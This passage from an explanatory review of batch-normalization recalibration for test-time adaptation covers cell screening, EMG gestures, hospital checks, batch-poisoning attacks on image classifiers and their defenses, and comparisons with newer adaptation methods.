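In Sypetkowski and colleagues' experiments, AdaBN closed three-quarters of the gap between new and familiar experimental batches. However, their version of AdaBN also changes training by drawing each minibatch from a single experimental batch, much as ARM-BN draws each one from a single group. They didn't recompute the statistics of a normally trained network, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point gain would remain without the change in training.

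The last column shows how accurately a small classifier can identify the experimental batch from the network's features. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. AdaBN left some batch information in the features. Adversarial training, which trains the features to make such a classifier fail, removed that information for the batches seen in training, yet the adversarial network did worse than the ordinary one on new batches. How well a method removes information about known batches is therefore a poor measure of whether the network will work on new ones.

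RxRx1 is unusually favorable to recalibration because every experimental batch has, by design, almost the same mix of classes. *RxRx1-wilds*, the version in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), has one image of every class in each of its 33 training batches. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) still uses both versions to test correction methods. Good results on these datasets don't show that recalibration would work in a hospital where the share of sick patients differs from that in the training data.

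As with the prostate scans, scaling the input images made a large difference. Sypetkowski and colleagues took the mean and standard deviation of each color channel from different sets of images:

| Images that supply the input statistics | Ordinary BN | AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 60.8% | 78.4% |
| The same experimental batch | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| Only the control images of that batch | 68.4% | 83.6% |
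| The same plate | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| Only the control images of that plate | 73.4% | 81.7% |
| The image itself | 75.1% | 87.1% |

Scaling each image by its own statistics raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 14 points, more than AdaBN later added. Each experimental batch has four plates, the trays that hold the cells, and the better results with plate statistics suggest that conditions also vary between plates. With AdaBN, however, plate statistics worked slightly worse than whole-batch statistics, and it is unclear why.

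Using only the control images worked almost as well as using all the images. Every plate includes the same 30 control treatments, so differences between the controls on two plates reflect the equipment and procedure rather than the choice of treatments. Using the controls is therefore a way to avoid confusing a technical shift with a change in class mix, at least for the input statistics.

### Muscle signals from later sessions

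Electromyography (EMG) records muscle activity through electrodes on the skin, and a prosthetic hand can use it to recognize the grip its user intends. The signals change as muscles tire and when the user puts the electrodes back on in a slightly different place. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (Touko, Ellis and colleagues, January 2026) tested recalibration on ten people who each performed seven grips in ten sessions over five days. The study trained a small convolutional network on each person's first five sessions and tested it on the last five.

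The network's accuracy was 85.1% on held-out data from the training sessions but 56.6% on later sessions. Recalibration raised the latter to 68.9%, recovering 43% of the lost accuracy. These figures exclude the rest periods between grips. On complete recordings, recalibration raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.9%.

The best target weight depended on how much data the network had from the new session. With two or four repetitions of a grip, a high weight could make the network less accurate than before. With seven or 14, a high weight worked well, and accuracy reached about 69%. This is probably partly because fewer repetitions cover fewer of the grips. If each repetition is equally likely to be any of the seven grips, two repetitions include at most two of them, seven include between four and five on average, and 14 include about six.

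Touko and colleagues therefore let the weight rise during the session:

w = min(1, s · t/T)

Here t is the number of samples so far, T is the expected number in the session, and s sets how quickly the target statistics take over. With s = 2, they take over completely halfway through the session. A high s made the error fall sooner but also made it fluctuate, and no single value was best throughout. It took tens of seconds of data for the error to improve reliably.

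A larger method reached a final accuracy of 69.8%, almost the same as recalibration. It describes the source features with a mixture of bell curves and trains a small set of added weights until the new session's features match. It needed much less data than recalibration. With a tenth of one repetition, it gained about 13 points, while recalibration gained almost nothing. Methods that had labeled examples from the new session were more accurate, and the best reached 80.3%.

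Statistics computed from one session also lowered accuracy on other sessions, by 9 points when they came from a tenth of a repetition. A device should therefore return to its source statistics when the user takes the electrodes off, instead of starting the next session with the last session's values.

### What a hospital would have to check

All these results come from existing datasets, and none of the studies tested a recalibrated network in routine care. A hospital would need its own evidence. The most direct test is to run the network on the same labeled sample of local patients with source statistics, with target statistics and with a mixture of the two, and compare the errors.

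The sample needs many patients, not just many images. If accuracy is about 90%, the standard error with 100 independent patients is 3 percentage points. A test of that size would probably reveal a loss as large as the one at hospital C4, but not a loss of 2 points. The test should also count missed disease and false alarms separately, because if 5% of patients have a disease, a network that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate. Recalibration can change how often the network's score crosses the threshold for raising an alarm, so a threshold chosen at the source hospital also needs checking.

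The hospital can check the statistics without new labels by splitting its patients into two random groups, computing the statistics from each, and comparing the resulting predictions on a third group. If many predictions differ, the statistics depend too much on which patients supplied them. Splitting slices at random instead of patients would miss this problem, because slices from the same patient would end up in both groups.

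The hospital can test whether the patient mix affects the results by using existing diagnoses to form one group with few sick patients and another with many, then recomputing the statistics on each. If the model's predictions for the same scan clearly differ depending on which statistics it uses, recalibration is unsafe when the share of sick patients is uncertain or changes over time. Scanning the same few volunteers on the old and new machines would help separate the effect of the equipment from that of the patients, much as the control images do in RxRx1.

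Before recalibrating, the hospital should check that it prepares its images exactly as the developers did. In both the prostate and the cell studies, scaling the input images helped more than changing the BN layers. A missing preprocessing step could therefore look like a difference between scanners, and recalibration might hide the mistake without fully correcting it.

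## Can one hostile input change the predictions for the rest of the batch?

One hostile input can change the other predictions if the network takes its normalization statistics from the batch it is classifying. Each input contributes to the mean and variance that normalize all the others, so an attacker who supplies some of the inputs can change the prediction for someone else's. Park, Hwang and colleagues found in *MedBN* (2024) that one hostile image in a batch of three changed the label of a chosen pixel in another image in 69% of attempts. A larger batch reduces the influence of a single image, but the attacker can respond by adding more hostile images.

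### One channel and one extreme value

Suppose nine ordinary inputs give a channel the activations −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 12/9 = 1.33. A tenth input then gives an activation of 20:

new mean = 20/10 = 2

new variance = (12 + 400)/10 − 2² = 37.2

The standard deviation rises from 1.15 to 6.10, and the ordinary activations come out as follows (with γ = 1 and β = 0):

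| Activation | Output without the extreme value | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.73 | −0.66 |
| −1 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0 |

The outputs for the nine ordinary inputs are now all zero or negative, so a rectifier sets them all to zero and the channel no longer carries any information about those inputs.

An attacker can shift the ordinary activations in one channel only so far, because an extreme value raises the variance as well as the mean. If a share q of the activations lies at a distance L from the ordinary mean, the pooled mean moves by qL, but the pooled standard deviation is at least L√(q(1 − q)). The ordinary activations therefore shift by at most √(q/(1 − q)) after normalization, however large L is. This bound is 0.33 when q is 10% and 0.5 when q is 20%. Most of the damage in the example comes from the ordinary activations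 losing their spread. In a real network, though, each BN layer passes its distorted output to the next, and an attacker can choose images that disturb many channels at once.

### An attacker who can see the whole batch

The main study of this weakness is *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023). Its attacker knows the network's weights and can see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but doesn't need the training data and cannot alter other people's images. The attacker optimizes their own images so that the combined effect on the batch statistics pushes the prediction for one chosen image toward a chosen wrong label.

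The researchers used batches of 200 images at corruption severity 3, with a random image and a random wrong label in each batch. The table shows how often the network gave that label under recalibration alone:

| Share of hostile images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | | | 80.8% |
| 5% | 25.9% | 46.8% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 55.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 20% | 92.8% | 100% | |

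Methods that also train γ and β, such as Tent, were slightly less vulnerable. With 20% hostile images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded against Tent 83.9% of the time. Recomputing the statistics is therefore enough to create the weakness, even if the weights don't change.

An attack's success depends more on the attacker's share of the batch than on the batch's size. Park and colleagues kept the share at about 20% on CIFAR-10-C and found success rates of 84% to 88% for every batch size from 16 to 200. Success also depends on the type of corruption. With five hostile images on ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues succeeded every time on images with defocus blur but 48% of the time on brightened images, which the network classifies more accurately to begin with.

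They suspected that networks with more BN layers are easier to attack, but their results only partly support this. With 20% hostile images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack worked 92.8% of the time on a ResNet-26, which has 28 BN layers, and 79.1% of the time on VGG-19, which has 16. With 5% hostile images, it worked less often on the ResNet-26 (25.9%) than on VGG-19 (41.7%).

An attacker can also aim to lower overall accuracy. When 10% of the images were hostile, the error on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0%. Recalibration had lowered the error by more than 12 points compared with source statistics, and the attack raised it by over twice that amount.

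Neither inspecting the images nor monitoring accuracy reliably reveals an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, an attack designed to preserve the other predictions still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the remaining images by only about 2 points. On ImageNet-C, attacks using almost invisible changes nearly always succeeded, but the attacker had to control 32 of the 200 images in the batch.

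### What if the attacker sees only their own images?

Customers of an online service can't normally see one another's uploads, so it is a strong assumption that the attacker sees the whole batch. The weights are easier to obtain, since many networks are public. Recalibration doesn't change the weights, so the public ones still match the system's however long it runs.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier work overstated the danger. They modified the attack by Wu and colleagues to use only the attacker's own images and tested it on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Tent's error rose from 19.7% to 26.0%, while the error of ROID, a more advanced method, rose only from 16.4% to 17.8%.

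Their own attack raised Tent's error to 73.9%. It uses images that make the network very uncertain, which cause large, harmful weight updates in methods like Tent. Recalibration doesn't update weights, and these tests didn't include recalibration alone, so this result is only weak evidence of how vulnerable recalibration is.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a more recent attack that gets around the restriction in another way. The paper assumes that the attacker can't see other users' images but can get a chosen pattern, or trigger, into some of them, for example by putting a sticker on an object that other people photograph. The hostile images then change the batch statistics so that the network gives any image with the trigger a chosen label.

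The attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% of the time on ImageNet-C. Without the hostile images, the network gave the chosen label to fewer than 4% of the images with the trigger. The mix of classes predicted for all other images stayed close to normal, so a check on the average prediction would probably miss the attack.

All five methods in these tests also train γ and β. But Nguyen and Nguyen designed the hostile images using a copy of the network with fixed weights, where one image can affect another only through the batch statistics, so recalibration alone is probably vulnerable too.

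The trigger still restricts the attack, because the victim's image has to contain something the attacker chose. The evidence that an attacker can control the prediction for an untouched image comes from attacks in which the attacker could see that image.

### Defenses and their cost

Park and colleagues compared several defenses against an attacker who sees the whole batch and knows which defense is in use. The table gives their results at severity 5 without training any weights. The attacker controls 20% of each batch on CIFAR-10-C and 10% on ImageNet-C.

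| Statistics | Attack success, CIFAR-10-C | Attack success, ImageNet-C | Error without attack, CIFAR-10-C | Error without attack, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current batch | 83.9% | 97.8% | 14.9% | 66.6% |
| Mixed with source; last layers use source only | 33.9% | 32.2% | 15.3% | 66.6% |
| Running average that starts from source | 18.2% | 11.0% | 14.9% | 68.4% |
| Median in place of the mean | 19.2% | 0.4% | 15.2% | 69.6% |
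| Medians for both center and spread | 2.9% | 0.3% | 18.4% | 85.1% |

Giving the source statistics more weight reduces the attacker's influence, because the attacker can't change them. This doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images was generally highest with a weight of about 0.5 on the target statistics and fell sharply only below 0.3. They recommend 0.4.

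The attack changed the statistics mostly in the last few layers, so a second defense was to keep the source statistics there. On ImageNet-C, the two defenses together cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 50% when 10% of the images were hostile. When 20% were hostile, it was still about 80%.

This combination protects a single image better than it protects overall accuracy. In Park and colleagues' tests of attacks on all images in CIFAR-10-C, the error was 28.0% with the combination and 31.0% without it.

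Park and colleagues used a running average that gave the current batch a weight of only 0.2, and it resisted the attack well when just one batch contained hostile images. But the average carries hostile values over to later batches. When every batch contained hostile images meant to lower overall accuracy, the error on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the 15 corruption types, rose from 21.7% to 24.1%. With statistics from the current batch alone, the error stayed at 31.0%, since the network discards those statistics after each prediction.

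**Medians in place of means.** In the example with ten inputs, the mean moves from 0 to 2, but the median stays at 0. Park and colleagues therefore center each channel on its median, a method they call MedBN. They still compute the variance as an average, now of the squared distances from the median:

variance = (12 + 400)/10 = 41.2

The ordinary activations keep their signs but lose most of their spread, so one extreme value can still suppress a channel. For example, an activation of 2 becomes 0.31 instead of 1.73.

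Park and colleagues prove that hostile values can't move the median arbitrarily far unless they make up at least half of the total, but a smaller share can still move it some distance. If 20% of the values are hostile and lie above all the ordinary ones, the median sits at the 62.5th percentile of the ordinary values. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve, that is 0.32 standard deviations above their center. In the experiments on CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate against MedBN rose from 7% when 5% of the images were hostile to 38% when 40% were.

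Using a median for the spread too (the median distance from the center) stops nearly all attacks but lowers accuracy far more. Su and colleagues report an error of 82.1% for an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the same severity, so this version does worse than no recalibration. Part of the reason may be that Park and colleagues' formula leaves out a correcting constant. For a bell curve, the median distance is only 0.67 standard deviations, so dividing by it makes the activations 48% too large.

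The low success rates of attacks on MedBN may also overstate its protection. A small change to a value doesn't move the median unless that value is the middle one, so an optimizer attacking MedBN directly gets little gradient information. Nguyen and Nguyen instead designed their images against ordinary BN, and those images succeeded against MedBN about 80% of the time. Their attack relies on a trigger, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the lower ones, but it shows that MedBN isn't a complete defense.

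**Networks trained to resist attacks.** On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when 8 of the 200 images were hostile. With 32 hostile images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. With recalibration, the adversarially trained networks were about as accurate on corrupted images as an ordinary network.

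Some adaptation methods ignore images on which the network is uncertain, but this does little to remove hostile images because the network tends to be confident about them. In Park and colleagues' tests, hostile images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of the remaining images afterward.

**Statistics from trusted data.** With all the defenses so far, the attacker's images still contribute to the statistics, so they can still affect the other predictions in the batch. Computing the statistics in advance and freezing them prevents this, provided that the attacker had no influence on the data used. In Nado and colleagues' test, freezing reduced accuracy only slightly, but if conditions change, someone has to collect new trusted data.

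Freezing the statistics can also make an attack worse. If the data used to compute them includes hostile images, those images affect every later prediction until the statistics are recomputed. The first batch from a public service is therefore a poor choice for computing them.

A service could instead form each batch from a single user's images, so that attackers could disturb only their own results. But many of these batches would be small or contain mostly one class, and either condition reduces the accuracy of recalibrated networks.

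### Does recalibration protect the altered image itself?

The better-known kind of adversarial attack alters the same image that the network misclassifies. It also works on networks that use source statistics. Users can prevent it by keeping their own images secure, but they don't control the other images in a shared batch.

There is some evidence that batch statistics help a network classify attacked images. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) tested a network on attacked images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Accuracy was 7% with source statistics and 69% with statistics from the batch of attacked images. However, the images in that batch may all have shifted in a similar way. A single altered image among ordinary ones would barely change the statistics, so recomputing them would probably do little to help the network classify it.

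The gain might also disappear if the attacker took the batch statistics into account. Wu and colleagues cite later evaluations in which defenses that adapt to the test data improved robustness only slightly.

In *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Lo and Patel (2024) use a second, pretrained network to supply clean statistics and train the main network to work with them. They report better robustness on images and video. Because the method requires training, these results don't show that recalibrating an existing network would have the same effect.

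## What does it add to pretrained models, newer methods and networks without batch normalization?

In tests from 2020, recomputing the statistics did not improve networks pretrained on billions of images. Networks with group or layer normalization have no source statistics to replace, although a related method can correct their activations. Newer adaptation methods for batch-normalized networks usually recompute the statistics too. In one 2026 comparison, this step alone produced 87% of the best method's gain on CIFAR-10-C, 56% on ImageNet-C and none on DomainNet126.

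### Pretraining on 3.5 billion images

Schneider and colleagues recalibrated three versions of ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network with BN. Two of them had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images before training on ImageNet.

| Network | Training images | mCE, source statistics | mCE, target statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 |
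| Wider ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7 | 47.3 |

The first two networks have the same architecture. Pretraining alone lowered the mCE by 14.9 points and recalibration alone lowered it by 9.9, but recalibrating the pretrained network lowered it by only another 0.1. Recalibration made the wider network's mCE worse.

A low starting mCE doesn't explain this. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix started at 44.5, and recalibration lowered its mCE to 38.0.

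Schneider and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining can remove the difference in means and variances between clean and corrupted images. The source statistics would then already suit the corrupted images, and replacing them could only add errors. It may also be that the statistics still shift but the later layers have learned to tolerate it. Measuring the distance between source and target statistics in the pretrained networks, as the researchers did for a ResNet-50, would help distinguish the two explanations. Until then, recalibration is worth testing on each pretrained network, for example with artificially corrupted labeled images, because the result doesn't establish that pretraining always makes it useless.

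### Group normalization and Fixup

Schneider and colleagues also measured the mCE of residual networks that use group normalization or Fixup instead of BN:

| Network | BN, source statistics | BN, target statistics | Group normalization | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 67.6 |

Both alternatives did better than BN with source statistics, but recalibrated BN beat the better alternative by 7 to 10 points at every depth. The Fixup ResNet-50 had 24.2% error on clean images and the BN network had 23.9%, so a difference in ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the result. Schneider and colleagues conclude that BN isn't what makes networks sensitive to corruptions. They think corruptions also shift the activations of networks without BN, but that the shift is harder to correct there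 because it can't be seen in separate statistics.

Group normalization computes one mean and one variance for each image across all positions and channels in a group. Suppose a group has two channels, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on a clean image. If a corruption turns every activation x in both channels into 0.5x + 2, the group's mean becomes 2 and its standard deviation becomes 0.5, so the layer recovers x by itself. If the corruption changes only the first channel, the group's mean becomes 1 and its variance becomes 1.625. The layer then outputs 0.39x + 0.78 for the first channel and 0.78x − 0.78 for the second.

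So group normalization can remove a change that affects only one image, provided that the channels in a group share it. Recalibrated BN can correct each channel differently, but only if the images share the change. This may partly explain why group normalization did better on ObjectNet, where the shift varies between images. It can't be the whole explanation, because Fixup did almost as well there without normalizing activations.

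The ranking on ImageNet-C also depends on the networks. Mehrbod and colleagues tested pretrained networks from public libraries. At severity 3, a ResNet-50 with group normalization reached 55.7% accuracy without adaptation, while one with BN reached only 53.1% after recalibration. The group-normalization network was already well ahead at severity 1, by 70.6% to 61.9% without adaptation, so its training was probably better suited to corruptions. Comparing two finished networks directly is therefore a better way to choose between them than relying on the type of layer.

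### Why layer normalization has nothing to replace

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. Layer normalization computes a mean and a variance over the features of each token, in the same way during training and in use. It stores only the learned γ and β, so it has no running mean or variance from the source data to replace. An image's output also doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

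But layer normalization doesn't remove every shift. For example, a token with features −1, 1, −1 and 1 has mean 0 and variance 1. A corruption that adds 2 to all four features leaves the normalized output unchanged. If it adds 2 to only the first, the features become 1, 1, −1 and 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, and all four outputs change, to 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58.

Some transformers contain a few BN layers. SegFormer-B5 has five, all in its final part. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* re-estimated their statistics on street scenes in bad weather, which changed the score by at most 0.4 points.

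### Adaptive quantile recalibration

Adaptive quantile recalibration (AQR), which Mehrbod and colleagues introduced in November 2025, carries the idea over by storing source statistics that the network itself doesn't keep. Before deployment, the method runs 10,000 training images through the network. For each channel, it records the percentiles of the values that leave the normalization layer, from the 0th (the minimum) to the 100th (the maximum). In use, it computes the same percentiles on each test batch and maps them onto the stored ones. If s_j and t_j are the j-th source and target percentiles, a value x between t_j and t_(j+1) becomes:

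AQR(x) = s_j + (x − t_j) · (s_(j+1) − s_j) / (t_(j+1) − t_j)

For example, if two neighboring target percentiles are 2 and 2.01 and the matching source percentiles are 0 and 0.02, a value of 2.005 becomes 0.01.

Matching percentiles can undo changes that matching means and variances can't. Suppose the clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a corruption turns each x into eˣ. After recalibration, the values that were originally −2, 0 and 2 become −0.70, −0.30 and 2.66. Exact percentile matching restores all three, because the corruption preserves the order of the values.

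Mehrbod and colleagues prove this for any corruption that preserves order, in a network with one hidden layer and exactly known distributions. The proof excludes the ordinary rectifier, which turns all negative values into zero. They also assume that the target values are transformed source values, so the proof doesn't cover a change in class frequencies. If a batch contains mostly cats, AQR still forces the batch's values into the distribution of the full training set.

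The extreme percentiles are hard to estimate from a batch, because its largest value is usually smaller than the largest from 10,000 images. AQR therefore stores the average minimum and maximum over 1,000 samples of 100 values each. With a ResNet-50 and batches of 128, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.8% to 33.7%. Judging by the scores, this test probably used the highest severity, where plain recalibration reached 32.5%. If so, AQR without this correction did worse than plain recalibration. Another variant, which clipped values beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles, lowered accuracy to 3.4%.

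AQR also needs many percentiles. With 11 percentiles instead of 101, accuracy at the highest severity was only 27.0%. Storing 101 values for each of a ResNet-50's 26,560 BN channels takes about 10.7 megabytes, compared with 0.2 megabytes for means and variances.

The table gives accuracy before and after correction at the highest severity, with batches of 128:

| Network | Correction | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
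|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with BN | Recalibration | 46.8% → 70.2% | 31.1% → 56.4% | 19.4% → 32.5% |
| ResNet with BN | AQR | 46.8% → 70.6% | 31.1% → 55.7% | 19.4% → 33.7% |
| ResNet with group normalization | AQR | 68.2% → 73.2% | 39.5% → 54.8% | 32.6% → 36.2% |
| Transformer, pretrained | AQR | 74.0% → 78.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% | 40.6% → 45.6% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | AQR | 58.7% → 67.3% | 31.1% → 37.6% | 24.6% → 29.0% |

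On BN networks, AQR scored at most 1.3 points above or below recalibration across all three datasets, three severities and two batch sizes. AQR is more useful on the other networks, where it gained 3 to 15 points at the highest severity.

Although AQR raised the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 with group normalization, at severity 3 it lowered accuracy on 10 of the 19 corruption types in ImageNet-C, including all four kinds of noise. The network's accuracy on frosted-glass blur rose from 21.2% to 36.9%. Both transformers improved on all 19 types.

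The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. On ImageNet-C it gained 5.0 points from AQR, slightly more than the 4.4 gained by a transformer of the same size without pretraining, so this amount of pretraining didn't remove the need for correction. This doesn't contradict the ResNeXt result, which involved far more images, a different type of network and a different correction.

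Recalibration requires BN layers, so Mehrbod and colleagues left it out of their tests on networks without BN. Their results therefore don't show whether these networks need full percentile matching. A simple control would store only each channel's source mean and variance after the normalization layer, and match those.

### How much of the gain in newer methods comes from the statistics?

Entropy-based methods such as Tent recompute the statistics and train γ and β to make predictions more confident. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (November 2026) attributes most of these methods' gain on BN networks to the recomputed statistics, but it cites papers from 2020 and 2021 for this. More recent results show that the statistics' share of the gain varies greatly with the kind of shift.

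*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (September 2026) compared recalibration with several full methods, using batches of 64 and the highest corruption severity:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet126 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 56.5% | 18.0% | 54.7% | 36.2% |
| Recalibration | 79.2% | 31.4% | 54.5% | 39.7% |
| Tent | 77.8% | 37.3% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
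| EATA | 79.8% | 42.0% | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 36.8% | 58.9% | 42.8% |
| AdaContrast | 82.6% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 40.9% |

CoTTA and AdaContrast both train a student network with help from a teacher. On CIFAR-10-C, recalibration gained 22.7 points and AdaContrast, the best method, gained 26.1. On ImageNet-C, recalibration gained 13.4 points and EATA 24.0, and on the artistic images of ImageNet-R they gained 3.5 and 9.6. On DomainNet126, recalibration lost 0.2 points, while AdaContrast gained 7.3. Training weights therefore contributed the largest share of the gain where recalibration helped least.

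The share also depends on how many updates a method can accumulate. In Mehrbod and colleagues' experiments, Tent did no better than recalibration on ImageNet-C because they restored the original weights after every batch and allowed only one update per batch. In the table above, Tent kept its updates from batch to batch and beat recalibration by 5.9 points.

But updates that carry over between batches can also accumulate errors. When the 2026 study repeated each test sequence 20 times, Tent's average accuracy was only 20.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 11.1% on ImageNet-C. Recalibration stayed at 79.1% and 31.4%, because it computes new statistics for each batch and never changes the weights.

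To avoid such collapses, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* proposes a teacher whose weights never change. With this version of three methods, the study ran two ablations on the repeated sequences. One switched off all training and only updated the statistics. The other trained the student as usual but kept the teacher's statistics at their source values. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks, where the unadapted network scored 41.4%:

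| Method | Statistics only | Full method | Full method, source statistics in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 50.7% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| CoTTA | 51.1% | 49.8% | 38.7% |
| RoTTA | 46.3% | 52.2% | 41.6% |

Recomputing the statistics alone gave 59% of AdaContrast's gain and 45% of RoTTA's. For CoTTA, training the student made the average slightly worse. RoTTA scored lower with statistics alone because it averages them in its own way, which did worse here than using each batch's statistics.

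The last column shows that the statistics also affect how much the extra training helps. With source statistics, the teacher gives the student worse guidance, which removed all of CoTTA's gain and nearly all of RoTTA's. Comparing a full method with recalibration misses this effect.

### Scores that don't depend on the test batch

The accuracies in these comparisons mostly come from test batches that share one kind of shift. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* tested a network on old and new domains together. The network learns labeled domains one after another. Before each new domain, it adapts to unlabeled images from that domain, then must classify images from all the domains so far, including the new one.

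The test-batch protocol takes its statistics from the test images, while the batch-independent protocol uses those estimated during adaptation. The table gives average accuracy for ResNets on six benchmarks with the adaptation methods Tent and ROID. In the last column, the network also kept 200 old images to train on again.

| Statistics | Test batches | No stored images | 200 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
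| Test batch | One domain each | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Test batch | Mixed domains | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| New domain's unlabeled images | Either | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| No adaptation | Either | 43.4% | 58.3% |

Without stored images, adaptation gained 17.5 points in the first row and lost 1.5 in the third. The first row is unrealistic for a system that doesn't know which domain each image comes from, because it couldn't batch the images by domain.

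Without stored images, adaptation typically raised accuracy on the new domain from 30.4% to 56.4%, but lowered accuracy on the domain learned just before it by 27.5 points, because the new domain's statistics replaced those that all the domains shared. The loss shrank to 0.6 points when each test batch held a single domain and supplied its own statistics. The loss doesn't matter for a device that will only see the new domain.

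A test on street scenes compared recalibration with Tent, again using statistics from the new domain. Without stored images, recalibration raised mIoU on the new weather conditions from 41.8% to 45.2%, and Tent raised it to 45.8%. On the conditions already learned, recalibration lowered mIoU from 58.7% to 48.5%, and Tent lowered it to 47.1%. The change in statistics therefore accounted for most of Tent's gain on the new conditions and most of its loss on the old ones.

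Transformers with layer normalization avoid most of this harm. Their predictions don't depend on the batch, so the two protocols give the same scores. On ImageNet-C, adaptation without stored images typically raised a transformer's accuracy on the new corruption from 48.7% to 58.3% and lowered its accuracy on the corruption learned just before by 2.2 points. All of that gain came from changes to weights. On DomainNet, adaptation didn't improve the transformer's accuracy.

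For BN networks, the researchers propose DOSE, which records simple statistics of each domain's images and early features. It uses these to estimate how likely each test image is to come from the new domain, and weights the new normalization accordingly. DOSE scored 55.8% without stored images and 61.6% with them, using no test-batch statistics in either case. It works only if the domains look different. On a benchmark where each domain showed different subclasses of the same 20 classes, it identified the right domain for 27% of images, barely better than the 25% expected by chance.
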